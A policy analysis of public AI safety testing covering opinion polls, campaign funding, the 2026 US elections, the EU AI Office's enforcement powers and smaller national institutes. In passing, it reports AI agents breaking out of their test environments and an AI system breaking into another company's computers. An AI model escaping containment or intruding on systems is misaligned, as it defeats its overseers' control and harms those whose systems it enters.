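Accidents make a policy entrepreneur's job easier. Voters can see who is at risk and who is responsible, and for a while a politician who blocks a law risks taking the blame for the next disaster. Upton Sinclair's novel The Jungle built support for meat inspection in a similar way. The attack on Hugging Face quickly prompted new proposals in Congress, but four months later none had become law. Because attention fades quickly, it helps to have a bill ready beforehand, as American drug officials did in the 1930s.

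### What people tell pollsters

Polls about testing come partly from survey organisations and partly from groups that want stricter rules. Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, which the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) dates to September 2025. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation published a second survey in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the polling firm Verasight published a third in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

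Among the advocates, the AI Policy Institute prints every question in full in *AI Toplines* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, published *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, and The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI hired YouGov for its *2025 Poll Results* (2025).

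| Poll | Date and sample | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | Independent experts test before release | 72% |
| Vigers and Lall | The same survey | The government tests | 48% |
| Vigers and Lall | The same survey | Each company tests | 37% |
| The Hill | May 2026, Republican voters | Mandatory rather than voluntary security testing | 71% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Independent review before release | 89% |
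| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | Government safety testing | 59% |
| Institute for Family Studies | 7 May 2026, 1,000 Americans | White House vetting of AI systems | 82% |
| Program for Public Consultation | 30 July–7 August 2025, 1,202 US adults | Government test for AI that makes important decisions about people | 79% |
| ControlAI | 16–17 January 2025, 2,344 UK adults | Mandatory testing by the UK institute | 82% |

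Americans in the Gallup survey clearly preferred independent experts to the government as testers. The three Gallup figures add up to well over 100 per cent, so people could evidently choose more than one tester, and the 52 per cent who did not choose the government were not necessarily opposed to government testing. An independent expert could also work under a government contract. Even so, the results give politicians little reason to think that voters want a state laboratory, and are closer to the private auditing that Brundage and colleagues propose.

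The AI Policy Institute used a more demanding wording than most. It described government experts testing advanced models for help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, then gave the critics' view that this could give the government too much influence and slow American development. Asked "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?", 59 per cent of respondents supported it, 23 per cent opposed it and 18 per cent were unsure. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, that was the lowest support for oversight among eight ways of asking.

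Voters gave firmer answers to other questions in the same poll. They preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent. Seventy-one per cent supported a bill that would make companies test their own models before release. They also supported putting the American centre into law by 64 to 17 per cent.

Wording probably explains much of the gap between 59 per cent and the figures above 80. Verasight's published answers run from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" with no neutral option, so unsure respondents had to pick a side. The Institute for Family Studies asked about a White House proposal, which 90 per cent of Trump voters and 79 per cent of Harris voters backed. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65 per cent of Republicans supported government testing, compared with 56 per cent of Democrats. Some people evidently think of the current president when asked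 about "the government".

The Maryland survey is the best test of whether support lasts once people hear the opposing arguments. Respondents read briefings and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both sides had checked. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, but 79 per cent still wanted the government test. The question concerned AI used in areas such as hiring, banking and health care, and people may feel differently about testing AI for hacking ability.

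Americans agree more on monitoring advanced AI than on whom to trust to run it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent rated monitoring of the most capable systems at six or higher. Asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents ranked partnerships between countries or between government and business above the American government, but the most common single answer was "none of the above".

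British opinion is at least as favourable to oversight. In ControlAI's poll, 74 per cent supported making the UK institute a regulator, and TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* reports that 87 per cent backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. In a survey of 11 countries in 2024 and 2025, support for an independent AI authority was highest in Britain, at more than four in five, according to academics writing in Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). By September 2026, 69 per cent of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6 per cent wanted less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

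None of the testing questions in the table asked people whether they would pay for it. The nearest evidence concerns AI research. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, and 46.5 per cent supported federal funding for AI research. Data for Progress' *A Strong Majority of Voters Believe Congress Shouldn't Fund AI Innovation* found that three in five voters in 2024 opposed spending nearly $32 billion of taxpayers' money on AI research and development. That sum is 3,200 times the American centre's yearly budget, and someone could oppose subsidising AI companies but still support paying for checks on them. These polls therefore don't show that the public wants tax-funded testing. It would be more useful to ask people whether taxes or a levy on developers should fund it.

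### Who organised, and what they wanted

AI safety campaign groups asked most directly for public testing. ControlAI wants compulsory tests by the UK institute, licences for developers, and bans on certain abilities, such as an AI system improving itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organise the 2024 appeal to Congress on behalf of the American institute.

Much of the movement's money comes from a few rich donors. This is one way around Olson's problem, because a donor who cares enough about the result can pay for a campaign alone, without waiting for millions of small gifts. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a very large cryptocurrency donation from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in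 Anthropic, so the donors are not entirely separate from the industry.

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns for a single, light set of national rules. Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favour safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026. When a developer funds a campaign for stricter rules, it is hard to tell whether the resulting pressure comes from the public or from the industry.

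Other organisations had different priorities. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 and won contracts limiting how studios could use AI, but their unions' aim was to protect jobs and pay. Child-safety groups have campaigned over rules and products. Common Sense Media, in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), opposed the House's newly passed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. The British Internet Watch Foundation, which fights child sexual abuse material, does want compulsory testing before release. Four in five UK adults agreed in its poll, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*.

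In the Institute for Family Studies' poll, 87 per cent wanted evaluations of AI's effect on children and families, and 88 per cent wanted them for national security. Testing for harm to children would be quite different from the American centre's current work, and the June 2026 executive order covers only hacking. A government responding mainly to voters would probably have included evaluations for both.

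By 2026 the biggest popular movement over AI was against data centres. Residents worried about water, noise and electricity bills wanted to stop or limit construction, as did environmental groups such as the League of Conservation Voters. Some of that anger might turn into support for AI rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57 per cent said they would rather keep new data centres out of their community than allow them with no AI regulation. When the alternative was to allow data centres and put guardrails on AI, 47 per cent chose the guardrails and 38 per cent chose to keep data centres out. The guardrails could include help for displaced workers as well as safety requirements, so the result does not measure how many people had testing in mind.

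### The November elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 left Democrats with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They interpret the result as an apparent mandate to deal with AI, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

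Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the same poll as being about data centres alone, with 23 per cent calling them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent a "major" factor. The difference matters because a voter who dislikes a nearby data centre may have no opinion on who should test AI models. The exit poll in CBS News's *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also asked about data centres and found that they were a major factor for over half of voters. However, it also found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby.

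Voters' stated reasons for opposing data centres were mostly local. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres, including a ban in Ohio.

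In that survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to back Democrats, even after allowing for party and ideology. But Democrats might well have won without the issue. President Trump's approval stood at 38 per cent in early exit polls, and voters most often named the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News (2026)).

Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns, rather than funding for a testing laboratory in the Commerce Department. Hinojosa promised to halt data centre construction.

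Since the election, more of the discussion has been about AI itself. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new ones. Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to halt the most dangerous models. Most of these plans rely on disclosure, private audits or enforcement, and would not require a much larger public laboratory. Democrats have not settled who will lead on AI, because incoming committee chairs are resisting a special panel that might take over some of their work.

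### Was the public ahead of the policy?

The public was already concerned about AI before the first institutes opened. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, surveyed more than 4,000 British adults in November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 62 per cent of them said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and the figure later rose to 72 per cent. British ministers could therefore have known in 2023 that voters wanted laws, but they set up a laboratory and postponed legislation.

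Some organised pressure also came early. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, as well as new regulators, auditing and public money for safety research. It eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. The letter appeared a few weeks before Britain announced its taskforce, but ministers had already mentioned that plan, which focused mostly on adopting AI rather than on what the signatories wanted. The rival American political committees appeared only in 2025, long after both institutes were set up.

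Public opinion has also been too steady to explain the changes in American policy. In Maryland's surveys, support for a government test was 81 per cent in March 2024 and 79 per cent in the summer of 2025. In between, the Trump administration overhauled the American institute. Public attention had grown by 2026, however. Britain's extra £120 million that October came a month after LBC's poll, in which almost one in four people said that warnings about AI had led them to use it less or give it up. Although ministers cited security, public demand therefore explains that increase better than it explains the founding in 2023.

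The public demand explanation is harder to support in the United States. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026), in *Milken-Harris Poll*, linked Trump's reported interest in reviewing models before release to public concern. But the timing also fits alarm in government over Anthropic's Mythos, and the order Trump signed was weaker than the drafts. The centre's budget did not grow as public concern grew. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House pointed instead to Trump's new AI task force and a report on risks he had commissioned from his science advisers (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

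Politicians may respond to public fears before anyone campaigns on them. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators worry about voters who are inattentive now but whom a rival could stir up later. On this view, Sunak's promise of "peace of mind" in 2023 responded to a fear that nobody had yet campaigned on. Testing is a convenient response because it reassures people without imposing anything on companies. Sunak's successor Keir Starmer, whose party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, said in 2025: "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it" (Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*). That December, a minister all but ruled out a general AI bill, a day before a survey found that the public wanted an independent regulator (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation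 and regulator, survey indicates*).

This argument is hard to test because it can explain almost any popular policy after the fact, but it does imply that politicians should move furthest where they can see voters getting angry. That happened with data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but he announced a halt to new data-centre permits before the election, which he lost. Few politicians changed course as visibly on testing.

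A government that funded testing to reassure voters would want them to hear about it. British ministers do publicize their institute, but the secrecy around American testing in 2026 makes reassurance an unlikely motive there.

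## The European Union's AI Office

Unlike Britain, the European Union started with a law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. The office can demand access to a model to check whether its developer is obeying the law, whereas the British and American bodies test models that developers agree to share. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* described the AI Office as the only body of its kind with regulatory powers.

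Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act sets further duties for the most capable models, which it labels as having "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The risks include help with weapons or cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers therefore pay for most of the testing that the Act requires, and the taxpayer-funded AI Office checks it.

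### What the office can demand

The Commission's powers over these models run from a letter to a recall:

1. It can require a developer to hand over documents and answer questions.
2. It can evaluate a model if the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. Its own staff can do the work, or the Commission can appoint outside experts.
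3. It can order the developer to comply or to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer risks a fine for refusing access or breaking its other duties. Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3 per cent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

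The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for everything the developer's employees can see, including the source code and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what evaluators do, which would help keep the test questions secret. On paper, this is much more access than the UK institute gets by agreement.

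In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if initial evidence points to a breach of the Act. But developers do not need the office's approval to release a model, and the office does not have to test each one. Under the Act, public evaluation is a way to investigate a problem, while Britain's institute tries to test important models before release.

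### When the powers began

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | All the Commission's powers over those models: information requests, evaluations, orders and fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before August 2025 to comply |

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament passed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It did not delay the powers over general-purpose models.

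The package also made the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and let it inspect premises, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 38 extra staff, in addition to 15 it could move from other work.

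The office began with the mildest of its powers, formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned security, monitoring after release and developers' use of independent evaluators. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

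In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control. He also mentioned the power to recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise this power publicly over specific incidents. The Commission was still building secure environments to test models itself, so that it would not have to rely on developers' word (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026), although it already had the power to demand models.

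The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for cases where these fail. Mätzler found the office's approach before August "very cooperative". A developer's everyday dealings with the office may therefore resemble a voluntary arrangement, except that both sides know a fine could follow.

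### Staff, budget and outside contracts

In 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave these figures to a member of Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the skills to supervise models such as Anthropic's Mythos (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Because the office has many duties besides testing models, its safety unit is the fairer comparison with the British institute, which had about 90 technical staff a year earlier.

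The office has found it hard to recruit. In 2025 it had about 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It seems to have missed that target. It advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, could hire only EU citizens and took months to make an offer. At least two of its staff left for the UK institute that year. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and by August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

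Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the units handling safety and compliance need at least 200 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The amended Act requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources but does not define "adequate".

The Commission started the office with €46.5 million from existing budgets. In July 2025 it invited bids for safety-testing contracts worth €9.08 million, tied to its enforcement powers (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). Five of the six contracts each cover one danger: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and wider harm to society. Contractors run workshops with the office on how each harm might happen, set thresholds for concern and build tests. The tests are to be "private to the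 Commission", according to the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, leads the team that won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team will design tests and assess frontier models over three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). One of its members, SecureBio (2026), had earlier won a contract for biological tests from the American centre, so European and American public testing relies on some of the same private specialists.

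The Commission has not published how much of its testing outside suppliers carry out. The share is probably large, at least until the Commission's own test environments are ready, because the contracts cover much of the work, from the threat scenarios to the tests themselves. If all six contracts last three years, they cost only about €3 million a year, less than a twentieth of the UK institute's annual budget.

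When the Commission appoints outside experts for a formal evaluation, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object that an expert is not independent, but they neither choose nor pay the evaluator. These rules avoid the main weakness of Gujarat's old pollution audits. They may also leave few candidates, since many people who can test frontier models learned how by working for the companies that build them. The Commission can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists it appointed in June 2026.

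### How model evaluation entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Its impact assessment identified six problems: risks to safety, risks to fundamental rights, authorities without the powers or resources to check compliance, legal uncertainty for businesses, public mistrust, and differing national rules that could split the EU's market. Some of these reflect the market failure argument that buyers cannot judge a product. But the Commission mainly proposed making suppliers of high-risk systems check their own products. The assessment did not argue for a public laboratory to test frontier models.

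National governments added general-purpose AI to their version of the bill, which they adopted in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out. Earlier drafts had already covered the subject, so the chatbot's fame cannot explain why the governments took it up. They left most of the details for later.

Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted developers of "foundation models" to assess them with methods such as model evaluation and to involve independent experts. Its version also included a European AI office, though mostly to coordinate national authorities. Britain had announced its taskforce by then but did not set up its institute until five months later, so the idea of requiring evaluations by law did not come from the institute.

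Developers tried to limit these rules. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves, according to documents that TIME obtained. In May 2023 Sam Altman said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but withdrew the remark within days. The following month, executives from more than 150 European companies, including Siemens and Renault, warned that Parliament's version of the rules would damage Europe's competitiveness.

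The strongest resistance from governments came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. French ministers said they wanted to keep French AI independent. They mainly had Mistral in mind, a company that former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers had founded that April. Negotiators agreed in December on light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most capable. A few months later Mistral signed a partnership with Microsoft, which angered members of Parliament who had heard the argument about independence (Brussels Signal's *French AI push will cost €5 billion a year, report finds* (2024)).

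Campaigners helped build support for a strict law, but a state testing team was at most a minor part of what they wanted. In November 2021 more than 100 civil society groups called for bans on some kinds of surveillance, rights for people harmed by AI systems and more openness about how public bodies use them. The Future of Life Institute also pressed lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems.

Some support for enforcement comes from small technology companies, so not all business lobbying on AI pushes for weaker rules. Many of these companies build products on other companies' models and depend on the big developers to find and fix dangerous faults. In 2026 their trade body, the Digital SME Alliance, criticised Europe's silence after an AI system had broken into another company's computers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests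 regulators*.

### Outside evaluators in the code of practice

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it meets its legal duties.

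Under the code's chapter on safety, developers should have qualified outside evaluators test a model before release. A developer can skip the outside test only if the model is similar enough to one it has already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and found none. After release, the developer should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model.

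The second exception could matter a good deal while qualified testers are so scarce. Under the code, the developer also normally chooses the evaluator, which again raises the worry that auditors will want to please their clients. The Commission's power to send in its own experts partly addresses this, because a developer that seeks out a lenient evaluator risks a second test by someone it did not choose.

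Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. Christoph notes that companies that did not sign can expect more requests for information. The questions that the AI Office sent in August 2026 show how a voluntary code can acquire some legal force, since developers now have to explain their use of outside evaluators to a regulator.

### Testing as a by-product of regulation

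A regulator that cannot test a model has to rely on what the developer tells it. Once lawmakers had made the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, they had a practical reason to give it testers, whatever had led them to pass the law. In Europe, the explanations for public testing therefore mainly help explain why lawmakers passed the law, and only indirectly why the Commission has testers.

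A government with a duty to supervise AI developers must still decide how much testing to do and who pays for it. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit and contribute to the cost of the Commission's supervision. The AI Act requires neither from developers of general-purpose models. Developers benefit a little from this, but their visible efforts focus on weakening the Act's duties and penalties.

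That resistance is hard to reconcile with the claim that public testing exists to serve developers. A company might welcome free tests and still dislike the rest of the law, as OpenAI's later requests in Washington suggest. In Europe, however, a test can lead to a fine or a recall, so it is not much of a service to the developer. Developers' influence is easier to see in the less strict parts of the system, such as the exceptions in the code and the preference for discussion over formal action. They also benefit from having one regulator for their models instead of 27.

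The market failure explanation fits the law better. The Commission identified problems that suppliers would not solve alone, and lawmakers made the remedy compulsory. But officials had made that argument about AI in general two years before Parliament added evaluations of foundation models. Their first remedy relied on companies to check themselves, so something else must explain why the rules became tougher.

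Public demand is a plausible reason for the EU to fund public testing. The European Parliament is the EU institution closest to voters, and it pushed hardest for the rules, at a time when ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject. Its members defended the rules against three of the EU's largest governments. The evidence for public demand is therefore stronger in the EU than in Britain or the United States, but it concerns a law to restrain companies and protect rights, and public testing is one of several ways the law does this.

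National security had little to do with the EU's decision to test AI models, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and the AI Act excludes military uses of AI. The AI Office nevertheless tests whether models can help people make nerve agents or carry out cyberattacks, so a government can arrive at such tests through consumer and product safety. The Office has no intelligence service of its own to consult, which is one reason for it to buy expertise on weapons from contractors.

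Officials' habits best explain the form of the powers. The Commission had already used information requests, binding promises from companies and large fines to enforce competition law and, later, the rules for online platforms. Christoph notes that the procedure for accepting a developer's promises closely resembles the one in competition cases. Imitation of other countries mostly explains the office's title as a safety institute. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Commission gave the office that role only when governments announced their international network, after the Act had already defined the office's main job.

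This history also helps explain why Europe has the strongest powers but a fairly small testing team. Lawmakers fought over which companies the Act would cover and what it would require of them. They treated the laboratory as a detail of enforcement, and the Commission first funded it from existing budgets.

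## Singapore, Japan, Canada and Australia

Singapore, Japan, Canada and Australia all fund AI testing institutes, although companies in other countries build the leading models. None of the four had a law like the EU's AI Act when it set up its institute, so the institutes could not demand access to a model. The institutes also cost little. Australia's will get an average of about A$7.5 million (roughly US$5 million) a year, about a fifteenth of what Britain spends on its own.

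| Country | Start | Host | Public money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, June 2022; also the AI Safety Institute from May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre | Research on testing and on safer models |
| Japan | February 2024 | An agency under the economy ministry | Through the agency's budget | Guides, standards and testing methods |
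| Canada | Money announced April 2024, launch in November 2024 | The industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | Funding research |
| Australia | Announced November 2025, running by July 2026 | The industry department | A$29.8 million over four years | Testing and advice to regulators |

### What each country pays for

Singapore started well before Britain. In June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, its digital regulator and National Research Foundation put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre. The government hoped to make Singapore a trusted place for digital business, and the centre's researchers worked on problems such as how companies can analyse data without exposing it. In May 2024, the government also made the centre its AI Safety Institute.

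Most of Singapore's better-known work is for businesses that use AI. In 2022 the regulator released AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to check their own systems for qualities such as fairness and robustness, and which produces a report rather than a pass mark. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, is free software for testing language models with question sets and simulated attacks. In 2025 the regulator's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI, including a hospital and a bank, with 16 testing firms. A hospital in this position wants to know whether its own system summarises patients' records correctly, which is a different question from whether a frontier model could help someone make a virus.

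Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced an AI safety institute in December 2023, and it opened the following February inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Its stated job was to study how to evaluate AI safety and to help set standards. In September 2024 it published a guide to red teaming and a guide to evaluation, which has ten headings, including toxic output, privacy and robustness. It also worked with the United States to match Japan's guidelines for business to NIST's framework for managing AI risk, which makes it easier for a company to satisfy both. It had only about 30 staff in late 2025.

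Canada's C$50 million for its AI safety institute was about 2 per cent of a C$2.4 billion AI package that Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced in April 2024. Most of the package, C$2 billion, was for computing power. The government said the institute would use Canada's strength in AI research to understand the risks of advanced systems. C$27 million of the institute's money goes through CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics, while the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. Canada therefore funded mostly research and put much less emphasis on testing each new model.

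Australia's ministers responsible for AI, Ayres and Charlton, announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, without giving a budget. Their *National AI Plan*, published a week later, put the sum at A$29.9 million. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a list that the industry department prepared for senators, gives A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that.

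The Australian institute studies what models can do and the harm people suffer when they use them. According to the Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, existing regulators still enforce the law, and the interior ministry and intelligence agencies deal with the most serious security risks. The department argues mainly on economic grounds that Australia cannot benefit from AI "if people do not trust it".

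### Why a government might copy another

According to the imitation explanation, governments fund testing because other governments already do. An official with a few weeks to propose something about AI can save work by copying a British body that already has a name, a mission and a staffing plan. A government may also want to join an international group and think it needs an institute to be taken seriously there.

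A government may also simply want to be seen to act. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty tend to copy others that look successful or legitimate, whether or not doing so suits them. AI risk creates this kind of uncertainty because few ministers can judge which policy would work, though any of them can see what respected countries have done.

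The political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied how smoking restrictions spread among 675 American cities between 1975 and 2000. They distinguished learning, in which a city looks at how well a policy worked elsewhere, from imitation, in which it mainly looks at who adopted the policy. They found evidence of both, and smaller cities were more prone to imitate.

The dates suggest that Japan and Canada were imitating Britain. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 and Canada set aside money for one in April, before Britain's institute published its first test results in May. Officials may have heard good reports of the British institute in private, but they could hardly have known whether it made AI safer.

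Japan shows the clearest signs of copying. The institute's Japanese name is the English words "AI Safety Institute" written in Japanese characters. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wanted to double its staff quickly and eventually reach 200, on a par with Britain's. The reference to Britain suggests that the target was copied, although Japan could have reached the same number by assessing its own testing needs.

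### The international network

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their public AI safety bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met that November in San Francisco. Canada launched its institute eight days before the meeting, and South Korea opened one a week after. Canada had promised the money before the Seoul summit, so the network was not the reason it decided to create an institute, though it may well be why the launch came when it did.

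Australia and Kenya were founding members of the network without having an institute, and Australia announced its own a year later. The desire to join therefore does not explain well why Australia created one, unless ministers felt they had too little to contribute without technical staff.

The network helps small countries test models in languages that developers may neglect. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, members tested two open-weight models, from Mistral and Google, in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. The safeguards were generally slightly weaker in languages other than English. Developers have less reason to test in a language that brings in few paying customers, which leaves a gap that governments whose citizens speak it can fill. This market failure is an argument for funding a small institute, whether or not a country follows Britain's example.

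In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The old name no longer suited Britain and the United States, which had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own bodies earlier that year. Measurement was probably also easier for the Trump administration to support than safety. Australia had chosen the name "AI Safety Institute" days earlier, nine months after Britain dropped it, so Australian ministers were evidently not following Britain's choice of name.

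### Copying and common causes

Governments may have set up similar institutes because they had all seen ChatGPT and heard the same warnings from scientists, not because they were copying each other. The sociologist Max Weber gave a similar example: when people in a street all open their umbrellas at the start of a shower, they are responding to the rain and not to each other. It is hard to tell from the dates alone which explanation is right for the institutes.

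Singapore, Canada and Japan were already acting on AI before Britain provided a model. Singapore had funded its centre. Canada had introduced a bill in June 2022 to regulate high-impact AI systems. Japan, which chaired the G7 in 2023, started talks that May on common principles for advanced AI. All three were therefore worried about AI, or saw an opportunity in it, before the Bletchley summit.

The release of ChatGPT could have prompted any government to act, but it did not require a new body, outside the regulators, called an AI Safety Institute. Imitation explains why so many governments chose the same name and model. Singapore gave the name to a suitable centre it already had. Each government still set its own institute's budget and work, which is why Canada's mostly funds academics and Japan's mostly writes guides.

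Imitation therefore explains the form of these bodies in Japan and Canada well, as it does the name of Singapore's. It explains the funding less well, because Singapore committed its S$50 million too early to be copying Britain, and Canada's institute was a small item in a package that the government wanted for other reasons.

### Why Australia took so long

Australia attended the Bletchley summit in 2023 and signed the Seoul statement in 2024, but had no AI safety institute until 2026. Lundie, a lawyer, notes in *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the plan matches what other signatories of the Seoul declaration had done. This does not explain the delay, because the British model was available throughout that period.

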